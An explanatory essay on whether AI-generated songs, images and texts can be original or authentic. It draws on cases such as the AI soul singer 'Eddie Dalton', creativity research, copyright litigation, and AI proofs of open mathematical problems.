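# Can AI-generated creative work be original and authentic, and will human authorship keep its market value?

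## What original, authentic and derivative mean

Generative models are computer systems that learn from large collections of existing works, called training data, and produce new text, images, sound or video on request. They now write stories, compose and perform songs and make pictures at almost no cost per work. Philosophers, critics and psychologists disagree about whether such work can be original or authentic, while artists, economists and the companies that sell art disagree about whether buyers will keep paying more for human work. Both sides in each dispute use words that have more than one meaning, and a soul song from the spring of 2026 shows how easily those meanings are confused.

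"Another Day Old" is a slow ballad about ageing, credited to Eddie Dalton, a singer who does not exist. A team led by the producer Dallas Little, of Crusty Records in South Carolina, used AI to generate Dalton's voice, his life story and his face, which is that of a man of about sixty, grey at the temples. Nautilus' *AI Music vs. My Parents* describes the writer's 81-year-old father playing the song on his porch in the Midwest and remarking that it was new but sounded like the old soul singers. He and his wife had been sending it to their friends, and they seemed "deflated, bamboozled" when they learned that Dalton was not real. An older columnist, who had played the song several times and hoped to hear Dalton in concert, reported in The Korea Times' *Another day old* (2026) being "pleasantly tricked", and still liked the song after learning the truth.

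The press overstated the song's success. British papers put it at number two on the singles chart, but Complete Music Update, a trade newsletter, pointed out that this chart excluded streaming and that the song was not in the main Top 100 that week. It had about 1.7 million Spotify streams at the time, compared with more than 177 million for the song at number two on the main chart.

A case like this raises three questions: whether the song is new, whether it is anyone's expression, and whether it is worth more if a person made it. Answering one does not answer the others. A song could be new without being anyone's expression, or it could set a heartfelt lyric to stock music, and either could sell or fail to sell.

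### Originality

Psychologists who study creativity mostly rely on a two-part test that requires a work to be both original and effective. Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger set it out in 2012 as "the standard definition," and Kim and Runco note in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity* that the 2012 article is still the most-cited paper in the *Creativity Research Journal*. A page of random letters is probably original, but it fails the test because it does nothing for a reader. A note-perfect copy of an old soul hit also fails, even if it delights a room, because it adds nothing new.

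Effectiveness means that the thing does what it is for. With a song, that presumably includes holding or moving a listener, and here "Another Day Old" did well with at least some people. Among the comments that Horder (2026), in *Who’s listening to AI music?*, collected from under the track is one from a listener of 73, "having some issues", whom the song picks up. (Horder allows that some of the commenters may themselves be bots.)

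The cognitive scientist Silvia Rondini, who uses a version of this definition in her own experiments, told Nautilus that critics fault it for focusing on the product and neglecting the process and the person behind it. Researchers keep it partly because they can observe and score a product, which is much harder to do with a process. Judging only the product means that a model's work can qualify on the same terms as a poet's.

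Originality also needs a comparison set, since nothing is new except relative to something. Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Priming*, who train language models to give less predictable answers, make this explicit by turning the two-part test into arithmetic. They take a reference set of ordinary model answers to the same prompt. They convert every answer into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions, and they define a new answer's deviation as its average distance from the reference answers. A separate model grades the answer's quality, which they rescale to lie between 0 and 1. Then:

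creativity of an answer = deviation × quality

Because the score multiplies the two terms, incoherent text scores close to zero however strange it is, and so does a polished version of the answer every model produces. The score also depends on the reference set. "Another Day Old" could count as new compared with Little's earlier songs but thoroughly familiar compared with soul music as a whole. The showbusiness reporter Roger Friedman thought the Dalton songs were excellent and praised them for recalling Sam Moore and Wilson Pickett, whose best-known records date from the 1960s.

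Margaret Boden, a British philosopher and cognitive scientist, named the two comparisons that matter most. An idea is psychologically creative, or P-creative, if it is new to the person who has it. It is historically creative, or H-creative, if nobody has had it before. A teenager who ends a poem by repeating its first line, without having seen this done, is P-creative, even though poets have used the device for centuries. The first poet to do it was also H-creative. Albalak and colleagues consider only P-creativity, because they say H-creativity is almost impossible to check outside fields like mathematics, where everyone knows which problems are open. They add that the two are converging for language models, because the more of the human record a model absorbs, the smaller the gap between what is new to it and what is new to everyone.

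Boden also sorted creativity by how the new idea comes about. In Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, she lists three forms.

- **Combinational creativity** joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Picasso's *Bull's Head* of 1942 is a bicycle saddle with a pair of handlebars for horns.
- **Exploratory creativity** searches within the rules of an accepted style for what nobody has yet found there. Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier* supplies preludes and fugues in every major and minor key, all inside the tonal system he inherited.
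- **Transformational creativity** changes the rules, so that works become possible which the old style excluded. Around 1908 Arnold Schoenberg stopped organizing his music around a home key, and a piece could then go where no tonal piece could.

The Bach example suggests that much great art comes from exploration, although writers after Boden often rank the three forms of creativity with transformation at the top. Boden held that AI could model all three, in some cases with impressive results. She regarded whether a computer could "really" be creative as a philosophical question with no clear answer. "Another Day Old" keeps to the conventions of an old genre, so any claim for its creativity would have to rest on combination or exploration.

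### Two senses of derivative

In ordinary use, a derivative work adds little to its sources. Horder describes AI music as derivative in this sense: human work squashed together, "cut and pasted in infinitely new ways". This sense was also at issue in Sweden in January 2026, when a folk-pop song by "Jacub", an AI-made singer, topped Spotify's national chart. According to Music Business Worldwide's *AI-created track blocked from Sweden’s Official Charts*, the song's Danish publisher, Stellar, had to deny that its team had used a living Swedish singer, Albin Lee Meldau, as a reference in their prompts.

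"Derivative" has a different meaning in copyright law, where a derivative work is a translation, musical arrangement, film of a novel or other work based on an earlier protected one. This sense carries no judgment of merit. Stanley Kubrick's *The Shining* is a derivative work of Stephen King's novel, but few critics would call it derivative. A court probably would not call a song derivative if it borrowed the general style of 1960s soul but no particular melody or lyric, though a critic may well do so.

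### Authenticity

In *Authenticity in Art* (2003), the philosopher of art Denis Dutton recommends asking "Authentic as opposed to what?" whenever the word comes up. He finds two main senses of the word. Nominal authenticity is "the correct identification of the origins, authorship, or provenance of an object". A work has expressive authenticity when it truly expresses the values and beliefs of a person or a society.

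Dutton's example is the Dutch forger Han van Meegeren. In the late 1930s a Rotterdam museum acquired *The Supper at Emmaus* as a Vermeer, after the leading Vermeer scholar of the day had hailed it as a masterpiece. Van Meegeren confessed in 1945 that he had painted it. The picture fails the test of nominal authenticity, however beautiful it is, because the test concerns where the picture came from. Strictly, only the label is false, since a van Meegeren forgery, as Dutton notes, is both a fake Vermeer and an authentic van Meegeren.

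The same reasoning applies to songs. As the work of a weathered singer called Eddie Dalton, "Another Day Old" is nominally inauthentic. As a Dallas Little production made with AI, it may be genuine, and then the dispute is over what the public was told. Little says that he labels every social media video as AI-generated, but Friedman (2026) reports in *AI Hit Music Maker Dallas Little, Creator of “Eddie Dalton,” Speaks* that the videos carry no such label. The case of Shayla Dunn was clearer. She was presented as a "new R&B singer", and her album reached the website SoulTracks in 2025 with a publicity sheet about her Connecticut upbringing. The editor, Chris Rizik, wrote a glowing review, but deleted it after noticing that she had almost no presence on social media and that the venue of her supposed live video had no record of her on the bill. In SoulTracks' *The fresh singer we fell for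 was really A.I* (2025), he still concedes that the music was pretty good, so he withdrew his recommendation of the singer without changing his opinion of the sound.

Expressive authenticity is harder to settle, because the makers of these songs claim it. "All of the songs are written by me," Little told Friedman, and Spotify lists him as composer. Stellar says of Jacub that the feelings in the music are real "because they come from real people". If Little wrote the words, they may express something of his, but the rasp in the voice suggests decades of life that nobody lived. Long before AI, when singers recorded other people's songs, listeners argued over how much of the expression lay in the lyric and how much in the performance.

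In *The Psychology of Artistic Authenticity*, Dillion, Hester and colleagues (2026) found across six studies that people judge art more authentic when it appears to reveal a mind, meaning the maker's lived experience, emotions and intentions. They think this explains why a copy can sometimes feel authentic. Edvard Munch, for example, painted *The Sick Child* repeatedly out of the same recurring grief, and viewers do not think less of the later versions. But a work can appear to reveal a mind without actually revealing one. The father on the porch thought he was hearing a man who had grown old. The recording did not change when he learned otherwise, so the song's *perceived* authenticity had depended on a belief that the recording alone could not confirm.

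### How a generative model makes a work

A text model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word-piece, or token. In training, it processes an enormous quantity of text. At each point it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. Developers usually train the model further on examples and ratings of good answers. To write a verse, the model computes the probabilities for the token that follows the user's request, picks one partly at random, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure with the longer text. Because of this randomness, the same request can yield a different verse each time. People word the request or supply material at the start, and at the end they discard most of the results and revise the rest. In *Better Days*,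 a thread on a guitar-teaching forum, an amateur songwriter describes writing the song, entering the lyrics, and then prompting the music generator many times until the vocals and orchestration come out right.

Many image models make pictures by removing random speckle, or noise, a method called diffusion. In training, a program adds noise to pictures, sometimes until nothing of the picture is left, and the model learns to estimate what was added. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and repeatedly subtracts some of the noise the model estimates, often dozens of times, while a numerical encoding of the user's prompt steers the result towards images that fit the words. A model that estimated the noise perfectly would only reproduce its training pictures, so new images depend on systematic errors in its estimates. Music generators use one of these two methods or a mixture.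 Here too a person words the prompt, compares versions and keeps one, and that contribution can be large. Rondini and her colleagues asked artists, members of the public and image models to make drawings from abstract shapes. Judges rated the artists' drawings the most creative, followed by the public's. Models given a human idea in the prompt came close behind the public, and models given only a bare prompt came last by a wide margin.

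### Terms for the market

The third question, whether a work is worth more if a person made it, needs three economic terms. Willingness to pay is the most a buyer would give for a good. A substitute is a good that buyers choose in place of another when it is cheaper or better. Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit, such as a song, story or picture.

The biggest change generative models have made is to marginal cost. In *AI Music Is Not Art*, Kirk (2026) describes a passenger in Rome whose Uber driver greeted him with a full song about the ride, naming him and his hotel. Kirk estimates that the driver had a few minutes to produce it and that human players would have needed weeks. No one would commission a band for a single taxi ride, so this song didn't take work away from anyone.

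Whether a generated song is a substitute for a human one depends on what the buyer wants it for. Horder sat in a café in Thailand where the television was playing Cain Walker, an AI country singer, and no one was listening. That café can replace a human singer with Walker without losing anything. But Horder's mother-in-law, who had fallen for an AI singer on YouTube, wanted tickets to a concert, and a recording could not replace that for her.

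The human premium is the extra amount that buyers pay for a work because they believe a person made it. Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI* reports that economists in Kiel and Hamburg found signs of one in music, where listeners were willing to pay less for AI-generated songs once they knew the origin. The premium depends on what buyers believe, even if they are wrong, just as Van Meegeren's buyers paid Vermeer prices for his forgeries.

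## The view that generative models only recombine human work

Critics who call AI-made work derivative, in the everyday sense, most often use the images of a parrot and a collage. Both date from the early 2020s, when models were much weaker than they are now. Critics writing in 2025 and 2026 have added more precise arguments, which are harder to answer.

### The parrot and the collage

The parrot image comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, an article about language models rather than art. (Stochastic means governed by chance.) In it, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) described a language model as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, "without any reference to meaning". They reasoned that a language pairs forms with meanings, while training text supplies only the forms. Readers supply the meaning themselves, because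 when they read a fluent paragraph they imagine someone who wanted to tell them something, even if no such person exists.

This argument is about meaning and implies little about novelty, so it bears more on expressive authenticity than on originality. Bender herself goes further in WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us*, which reports her view that these systems neither reason nor create, but put information together by probability.

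In January 2023 the artists Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued Midjourney, DeviantArt and Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Their complaint, available as an exhibit in Justia's *Getty Images (US), Inc. v. Stability AI, Inc* (2023), called Stable Diffusion "a 21st-century collage tool". They argued that a program which learns to rebuild pictures out of noise has in effect stored compressed copies of them, and that it responds to a prompt by blending copies with matching captions. They conceded that the output will seldom closely match any one training picture, but argued that it can "add nothing new" because "there is no other source of visual information entering the system".

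The concession makes this argument stronger than the word "collage" suggests, but its account of the mechanism is doubtful. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023) warned within weeks that the collage description "may not capture how such generators actually work". A diffusion model produces an image by removing noise, not by looking up pictures and blending them. The model is also too small to hold copies of all its training images. Early versions of Stable Diffusion were files of roughly four gigabytes, and the artists put the number of training images at over five billion, which leaves less than one byte per image, too little to store a single letter. A model can still memorize some of its training works, and researchers have measured how often that happens.

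The artists also predicted that Stable Diffusion could not draw a dog in a baseball cap eating ice cream. Few training pictures show such a scene, and they argued that the model "can never exceed the limitations of its Training Images". They printed some of its attempts. All the dogs seemed to be wearing caps, two seemed to be eating meat, and one, by the artists' own description, seemed to be eating ice cream. That last image contradicted their prediction, and later generators draw such scenes routinely.

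In October 2023 a federal judge dismissed all but one of the claims, calling the complaint "defective in numerous respects", according to Law360's *Andersen et al v. Stability AI Ltd. et al*. He let the artists amend it. According to Knowing Machines' *Andersen v. Stability AI*, he wanted plausible facts about how compressed copies inside the model infringed copyright. The case continued, and BakerHostetler's *Andersen v. Stability AI* lists March 2026 as the end of fact discovery. The court's decision will concern derivative works only in the legal sense.

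### Copied, recombined, or bound by the rules

"It only recombines" can mean at least three things, and different evidence would refute each of them.

The harshest version of this view is that every output reproduces pieces of particular training works. A single output with no close match in the training data would refute it, and the artists' own concession comes close to doing so. The claim that models *sometimes* copy is much easier to defend, but it doesn't cover everything they make.

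A milder version of this view holds that each output only rearranges elements that already existed. Refuting it would require finding an element that appears nowhere in the training data, and whether that is possible depends on what counts as an element. *Hamlet* is a rearrangement if the elements are letters, whereas much model output contains new elements if they are whole phrases. Unless critics specify the size of the elements in advance, no observation could count against the claim. Even where critics can prove rearrangement, it doesn't rule out originality. Picasso made *Bull's Head* from a bicycle seat and handlebars, and Schoenberg wrote atonal music with the same twelve notes Bach used.

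The most careful critics claim only that models never change the rules of a form. A single model would refute this claim if it produced a coherent body of work in a style that first appeared after its training data ended, or in another new style, without a person supplying the rule. Failures to do so are weaker evidence, since most human artists never founded a style either.

### The argument from likelihood

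1. Training makes a model produce what is probable, given the works it learned from.
2. What is probable is typical, and typical work is not original.
3. So a model's work is not original.

The psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for the most creative sentence it could write, and got one about a childhood kept in a jar of fireflies. When he asked for the most creative sentence in human history, it wrote about a universe that writes itself "one lonely word at a time". In Beautiful Minds' *Why AI can't be creative yet*, he attributes these results to averaging and concludes that "AI just isn't built for rarity". *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) quotes the writer Vauhini Vara, who finds ChatGPT's voice "polite, predictable, inoffensive, upbeat".

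David Cropley, who studies innovation at the University of South Australia, has turned the complaint into arithmetic. Dolan (2025), in *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity*, sets out the steps. Cropley starts from the two-part definition of creativity and multiplies effectiveness by novelty. After "The cat sat on the…", the word "mat" is effective because it is probable, and for the same reason it isn't novel. "Growling cloud" is novel and makes no sense. He therefore treats novelty as whatever effectiveness leaves over. If E is effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 1:

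creativity = E × (1 − E)

This product reaches its maximum of 0.25 when E is one half. Cropley places that score at the border between everyday amateur work and professional work. In a University of South Australia statement (2025), he says that a skilled writer can occasionally produce something truly original but that an LLM "never will."

The argument is weak where it infers that a model trained on likelihood produces the likeliest output. Suppose a model has learned the invented probabilities in the second column below for the next word after "The cat sat on the".

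| Next word | As learned | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 50% | 73% | 35% |
| sofa | 25% | 18% | 25% |
| windowsill | 15% | 7% | 19% |
| piano | 8% | 2% | 14% |
| coffin | 2% | 0.1% | 7% |

After "The cat sat on the", a program that always took the most likely word would write "mat" every time. A program that samples picks each word at random in proportion to its probability, so in a hundred tries it would write "mat" about fifty times and "coffin" about twice. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens these odds by raising each probability to the power 1/temperature and rescaling the results to add up to 100%. Once the program has written "coffin", that word affects the probabilities of the words that follow, and the story may go somewhere it would not have gone after "mat". If the most likely word had a 50% chance at every step, the probability of picking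 it ten times in a row would be about one in a thousand.

Training penalizes the model for giving a low probability to the word that really came next. The average penalty is smallest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies, so training doesn't push the model towards "mat" either. If two in a hundred such sentences end with "coffin", the ideal model gives "coffin" a probability of 2%. Sampled without adjustment, a perfectly trained model would produce odd words about as often as the people whose writing it learned from.

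Cropley's ceiling would also apply to a line of Emily Dickinson. The formula defines novelty as 1 − E, and E × (1 − E) cannot exceed 0.25 for any E between 0 and 1, whoever wrote the words. People can score higher only on a different scale. Dolan notes that this definition of novelty is a simplification, and that the calculation assumes either picking the likeliest word or simple sampling. Probability is also a poor measure of effectiveness, since a punchline often works because it is unexpected.

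Still, randomness alone doesn't produce good original work. Neuroscience News reports on a study in which raising the temperature made answers more varied but soon turned them into gibberish. The table doesn't show why, because its five words all make sense. A real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, most of them wrong at any given point, and a high temperature makes those more likely too. The study also found that the same "creative" ideas came up repeatedly, even across different models.

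*GENIE (2026)*, which introduces a measure of novelty for stories, cites several studies that trace that sameness to the later stage of training, when developers adjust a model towards the answers they want. If those studies are right, developers can change it. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that further training on one author's complete works largely removed the clichés. A critic can fairly answer that the model then drifts towards what is typical of that author. But if developers can alter the sameness with more training, it isn't a mathematical limit. The evidence better fits a remark in the University of Essex's *Study shows AI creativity may have peaked* (2025), about tests of 14 models, that AI "tends to circle around the familiar" without human direction.

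### The argument from sources

1. Everything in a model's output comes from human works.
2. Whatever comes entirely from existing works adds nothing to them.
3. So a model's output adds nothing.

This view generalizes the artists' "no other source" argument. But artists also learn from other artists. "All of us, artists, everybody, are copying from what we know," the copyright scholar Alex Sims says in the University of Auckland's *Artificial intelligence*. In Live Science's *Will AI ever be more creative than humans?*, the AI consultant Iliya Rybchin calls human creation "high-fidelity remix". Bach copied out other composers' music to study it, and his own work was still original, so dependence on sources can't by itself rule out originality.

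Critics reply that people also draw on their own lives. "No LLM wakes up with a childhood trauma," the publisher Alesha Brown told Live Science, and Kaufman says that his own sentences come from his heart and not from "the average heart of human history". Someone who watches a parent die and writes about it adds something new to literature. On this view, artists continually draw new material from the world, while a model can only recombine what earlier artists made.

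This argument identifies a real difference in how the work comes about, and it explains why Kaufman's firefly sentence feels hollow. The sentence contains no specific memory, as he points out. But the argument doesn't establish that model output adds nothing. Models also take in material from outside art. Image generators learn from ordinary photographs as well as paintings, and text models learn from letters, diaries and court records, the same sort of second-hand accounts of lives that historical novelists use. Users add more in their prompts. The song for the passenger in Rome named him and his hotel, which no song in the training data had done. Life outside art also doesn't explain all human originality. Much of what is new in a fugue lies in how the voices fit together, which is hard to trace to a childhood experience.

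The best evidence for the critics' reply is that models deteriorate when they train on their own output instead of human work. Joshua Yuvaraj, a law lecturer at Auckland, describes a model that draws a black cat, trains on its own drawing, and repeats this until the cat no longer looks like a cat. Computer scientists call this model collapse. People have learned from earlier human work for thousands of years without a similar collapse, presumably because they also keep looking at actual cats. They also throw away bad drawings, which nobody does in Yuvaraj's example. The example therefore shows that models need some outside input to avoid collapse, but it doesn't establish how much of that input could be human selection instead of new human work, or whether a work also needs someone who means what it expresses.

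### A model that had never seen Impressionism

1. A model learns the styles in its training data and searches within them.
2. Founding a style means making works that the existing styles exclude.
3. So no model can found a style.

People who make this argument accept that models combine and explore, and deny only that they transform. Franceschelli and Musolesi defend a version of it in *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026). They distinguish interpolation, which looks between known examples, from extrapolation, which looks beyond them, and "hyperpolation", which changes or drops the dimensions along which the examples differ. If the examples are songs at many tempos, interpolation gives a tempo in between, extrapolation gives one slower than any of them, and hyperpolation might give a piece to which tempo doesn't apply. They credit AI agents with only the first two, except where fine-tuning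 has pushed a model away from human patterns. That exception is large, because developers now commonly fine-tune models with rewards for correct or preferred answers. Their judgement also predates the AI results in mathematics of late 2026. They would count an agent that started "an unprecedented artistic style" as transformational.

A critic who holds this view would say that an image model trained only on every European painting finished by 1860 would never produce something like Monet's *Impression, Sunrise*, which was shown in Paris in 1874. In that training data, loose dabs of unblended colour mostly indicate an unfinished sketch, so the model would rarely present them as a finished picture, and people rating its output would mark it down when it did. The reviewer Louis Leroy made a similar judgment in 1874, when he thought that even half-made wallpaper was more finished than Monet's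 seascape.

Elements of a new style can appear in earlier work. Turner's *Rain, Steam and Speed* reduced a railway train to smears of paint in 1844, and a model that generates pictures with some randomness would sometimes take this further. But for one strange picture to become a style, someone has to see that the accident is worth repeating and then make many more like it. This is probably the strongest part of the critic's case, because people still largely do that selection for the model.

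The comparison between Monet and a model trained only on paintings is also unfair. Monet had seen photographs and Japanese prints, could carry ready-made tubes of paint outdoors, and spent years looking at light on water. A fairer comparison would give the model photographs, Japanese prints and books on optics as well, and would take into account that thousands of other painters could also observe light and use tubes of paint but kept working in the old manner.

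The answer also depends on how big a change must be to count as transformation. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) lists relativity and non-Euclidean geometry as transformations, and classes a celebrated move by the Go program AlphaGo as exploration because it stayed within the rules. But it also connects transformation with plot twists. It would be surprising if no model had ever written a good twist, while a standard as high as Impressionism would exclude nearly every human artist too. Models can at least follow a procedure for changing rules. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) describes a method in which a model proposes altered rules for a task and then searches for solutions under them, keeping only the changes that preserve the task and allow different solutions. A model using this method to write a detective story might drop the rule that the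 narrator is innocent, as Agatha Christie did in 1926, though it was the researchers who decided that a rule should change.

Researchers can now test this view for text by using models trained only on old writing. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) describes several such models, built partly to see whether they would rediscover later ideas. One of them, Talkie, was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930. Another, TypewriterLM, is the subject of *A Language Model from 1913* (2026). Researchers could test whether a model like TypewriterLM ever produces anything resembling *Ulysses*, which was published in 1922.

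Such a test would be easy to spoil. Later knowledge can leak into old text through modern notes or misdated pages. To check for this, TypewriterLM's developers use 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025, measuring how unexpected each one is to the model and whether the model can recall it. Telling a present-day model to pretend that it is 1913 isn't a substitute, since Yakura and colleagues warn that this doesn't reliably remove what it learned about later years. A failure would also be hard to interpret, because Talkie is far smaller than the leading models and loses track of long conversations. The tester can also leak the answer without noticing, since asking for a novel that follows one man's thoughts around Dublin for a single day already supplies much of the invention.

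## The view that originality can be judged from the work alone

The two-part definition of creativity requires a work to be new and effective, but it sets no condition on who or what made it. If the definition is correct, a reader can judge a poem's creativity by comparing it with earlier poems and asking whether it works, and it makes no difference whether a person or a program wrote it. Philosophers call this a product-first view. On a process-first view, the work must also come about in the right way.

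The psychologist Teresa Amabile built a research method on the product-first view. Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026), in *Creativity Reconsidered*, quote her position that "judges of creativity shouldn't need to know where a product came from". In her method, published in 1982, everyone makes the same sort of thing, such as a paper collage or a short poem, under the same conditions. Several people who know the field then rate the pieces for creativity. They work separately, go through the pieces in random order and compare them with one another instead of with an ideal. Amabile gives them no definition of creativity. If their ratings agree closely enough, each piece's score is its average rating.

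A researcher could add a model's collage to the ones being judged without changing anything else. The model might still do badly, as in Rondini's drawing study, where the unguided models came last. The method also reflects its judges' taste. Agreement among experts shows that they share a standard, and a panel of critics like Louis Leroy would probably have agreed in 1874 that Monet's seascape was unfinished.

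Margaret Boden defines creativity as the ability to produce things that are "new, surprising and valuable", which also seems to judge it by the product. But as Pearson and colleagues point out, in 2014 she granted computers only "apparent" creativity and preferred a working definition, based on process, that excludes them. She was not dogmatic about this, since she thought the word had many overlapping uses. She also argued that artists often work without a clear conscious intention, which makes it awkward to demand one from a machine.

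The philosopher Berys Gaut gives the best-known counterexample to the product-first view. Someone walking through a studio knocks over a set of paints, which spill onto a canvas and happen to form a beautiful and original painting. Gaut says this person was not creative, because the painting was pure luck, and most people would agree. But he still calls the painting original. His example shows that one good work doesn't prove its maker creative, but it leaves open whether people can judge a work's originality by looking at it.

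Pearson and colleagues propose crediting a maker with creativity when there is good evidence that it could produce new and valuable things again, and not at random. Stated intentions and a track record both count as evidence. They would call a black box creative if it kept producing masterpieces, even if it could explain nothing. The clumsy visitor fails this test because the next spill would almost certainly be a mess. A music generator is harder to assess because the public hears only the songs somebody decided to release.

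### Many candidates and a choice

The psychologist Dean Simonton treats that kind of sifting as part of creativity. *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (Simonton, 2022) develops Donald Campbell's 1960 proposal that a creator produces many variations, tests them and keeps the few that work. A variation is "blind" if the creator doesn't know beforehand whether it will succeed, but it needn't be random. When James Watson was working out how the four bases of DNA pair up, he knew that one of four arrangements had to fit, but he had to try them with molecular models to find out which.

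Simonton gives each variation three numbers between 0 and 1. The first, p, is the probability that the creator thinks of it straight away. The second, u, is how useful it turns out to be, and v is how well the creator knew this in advance. Then:

creativity = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

An idea that was unlikely to come up (p = 0.1), works well (u = 0.9) and began as an informed hunch (v = 0.5) scores 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.41. Solving a quadratic equation with the standard formula scores zero, because a mathematician thinks of the formula at once and knows it will work. A perfectly useful discovery that nobody expected scores 1. Unlike Cropley, Simonton lets novelty and usefulness vary separately, so a line of verse can be both improbable and exactly right.

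Simonton wrote about human creators, but generating a song fits his account closely. Suppose someone wants a chorus about growing old.

1. The person asks a music generator for a hundred versions. Because the program samples, they differ, and a few are unusual.
2. Nobody can tell before listening which of them will be moving, so v is low.
3. The person plays them and finds out how good each one is.
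4. The person keeps one, and perhaps asks for a hundred variations on it.

If one chorus in a hundred is worth keeping, a batch of ten has about a 10% chance of containing a good one, a batch of a hundred has a 63% chance, and a batch of five hundred has more than a 99% chance. So a generator whose output is mostly dull can still supply good songs if candidates are easy enough to produce. But this works only if somebody recognizes the good ones. Someone who couldn't, and picked at random, would have a one-in-a-hundred chance of choosing a good chorus, however large the batch.

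A person, like the amateur songwriter on the guitar forum, does the selecting for most AI songs and pictures, but software can also do it. Albalak and colleagues generated 64 answers to each prompt and used a second model's quality scores to help decide which ones counted. Their method produced an average of 22.8 answers that were new, good and different from one another, compared with 16.4 and 7.6 for two methods that trained the model directly. The public then selects again by listening or not listening. *From Something Old to Something New* quotes Simonton's description of the same order in human work: "first cognitive and then sociocultural selection".

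Simonton finds support for his theory in genetic algorithms, programs that mutate and recombine candidate solutions and keep the ones that score best. These programs solve real problems even though nothing in them resembles a mind. But a person still has to write the scoring rule, which is much harder for a song's chorus than for a delivery route.

Human variation probably isn't completely blind either. According to *A Neurocognitive Framework for Human Creative Thought*, researchers now broadly agree that it is partly guided towards what is likely to succeed. The same is true of a trained model, which produces far more singable choruses than noise. Simonton admits that his theory follows so directly from his definition of creativity that it can look like a tautology. The theory therefore can't prove that models are creative, but it does show that variation and selection could yield creative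 work even if the part that produces the variations understands nothing.

### Tests of divergent thinking

Psychologists have compared models with people mainly on divergent thinking, the ability to produce many varied ideas. The largest comparison, *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026), used a task that takes a couple of minutes, in which participants list ten nouns as different from each other as possible. A program turns the first seven valid words into vectors, and the score is the average distance between them multiplied by 100. Most scores fall between 50 and 100.

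The study compared lists from 100,000 people in five English-speaking countries with 500 runs of each model. GPT-4 scored above the human average, and Google's GeminiPro roughly equalled it. Claude 3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4-turbo and four open models (Vicuna, Pythia, StableLM and RedPajama) scored lower. At a high temperature, GPT-4 averaged 85.6, which was better than 72% of the people. In a wider set of models released up to June 2025, several beat the average person, but none beat the average of the more creative half. That is a fairly modest standard, which about one person in five would meet if scores follow a bell curve.

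Earlier, smaller studies had similar results. In *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task*, Koivisto and Grassini (2023) asked 256 people and three chatbots for unusual uses of everyday objects. The chatbots did better on average, partly because some of the human answers were poor, but the best human ideas matched or beat the chatbots' best. In *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, Hubert, Awa and Zabelina (2024) found that GPT-4 outperformed 151 people on three divergent thinking tasks.

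Larger models score higher on the ten-word task, but the gains shrink as size increases. Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026) found this in *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, after giving the task 700 times to each of 35 models, including ChatGPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-pro. They found the same pattern when the models wrote film synopses. They had to estimate the sizes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which the companies don't publish, but the pattern held without those models. They did not test Anthropic's larger Mythos, and they compared models only with the average score of 26,585 people, which was 80.86, so their results don't show whether any newer model scores as well as the top half of people.

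These scores are weaker evidence of originality than they look, because the program scores each list separately and doesn't penalize repetition. A model could submit the same good list 500 times without lowering its score. GPT-4 put "microscope" in 70% of its lists and "elephant" in 60%, while the most common human choice, "car", appeared in 1.4% of human lists. Rondini told Nautilus that such tests mostly reward the number of ideas, their elaboration and the distance between them. A model trained on a huge amount of text has an obvious advantage on those measures.

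A list of nouns also doesn't have to have any effect on a reader, so Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues compared haikus and film synopses by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Vicuna with human ones, using a similar measure of how widely the words range in meaning. The human texts scored higher. But the human haikus also strayed further from nature, the traditional subject, so some of their lead may come from ignoring that tradition. A better test of a haiku is to show it to readers without saying who wrote it, as researchers have done with longer fiction.

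### Theorems that nobody had proved

Mathematics is a much harder test of novelty, and AI systems passed it repeatedly in 2026. In May the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported that an internal OpenAI model had solved a problem Paul Erdős posed in 1946, about how many pairs among a given number of points can be exactly one unit apart. By December the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, also had a proof. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) names P versus NP as the biggest problem left.

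VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic's AI proved in November, concerns two calculations on a square grid of numbers. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In a larger grid, both calculations involve one product for every way of choosing a single number from each row and column. A 20-by-20 grid has more than two billion billion of these products. A shortcut gives the determinant without working them all out. Since the late 1970s, computer scientists had suspected that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. The proof shows that they were right, because the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid.

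In his November post "VP ≠ VNP", the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the result the year's most important in his field so far. Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line, had verified it. According to Fortnow, the proof adapts an existing tool for comparing the difficulty of calculations, then combines an argument about matrix rank with diagonalization, a technique that goes back to Georg Cantor in the nineteenth century. It uses almost none of the algebraic geometry that a long-running research programme had been developing for such problems. This looks like Boden's combinational creativity, and it produced something H-creative, meaning new to everyone.

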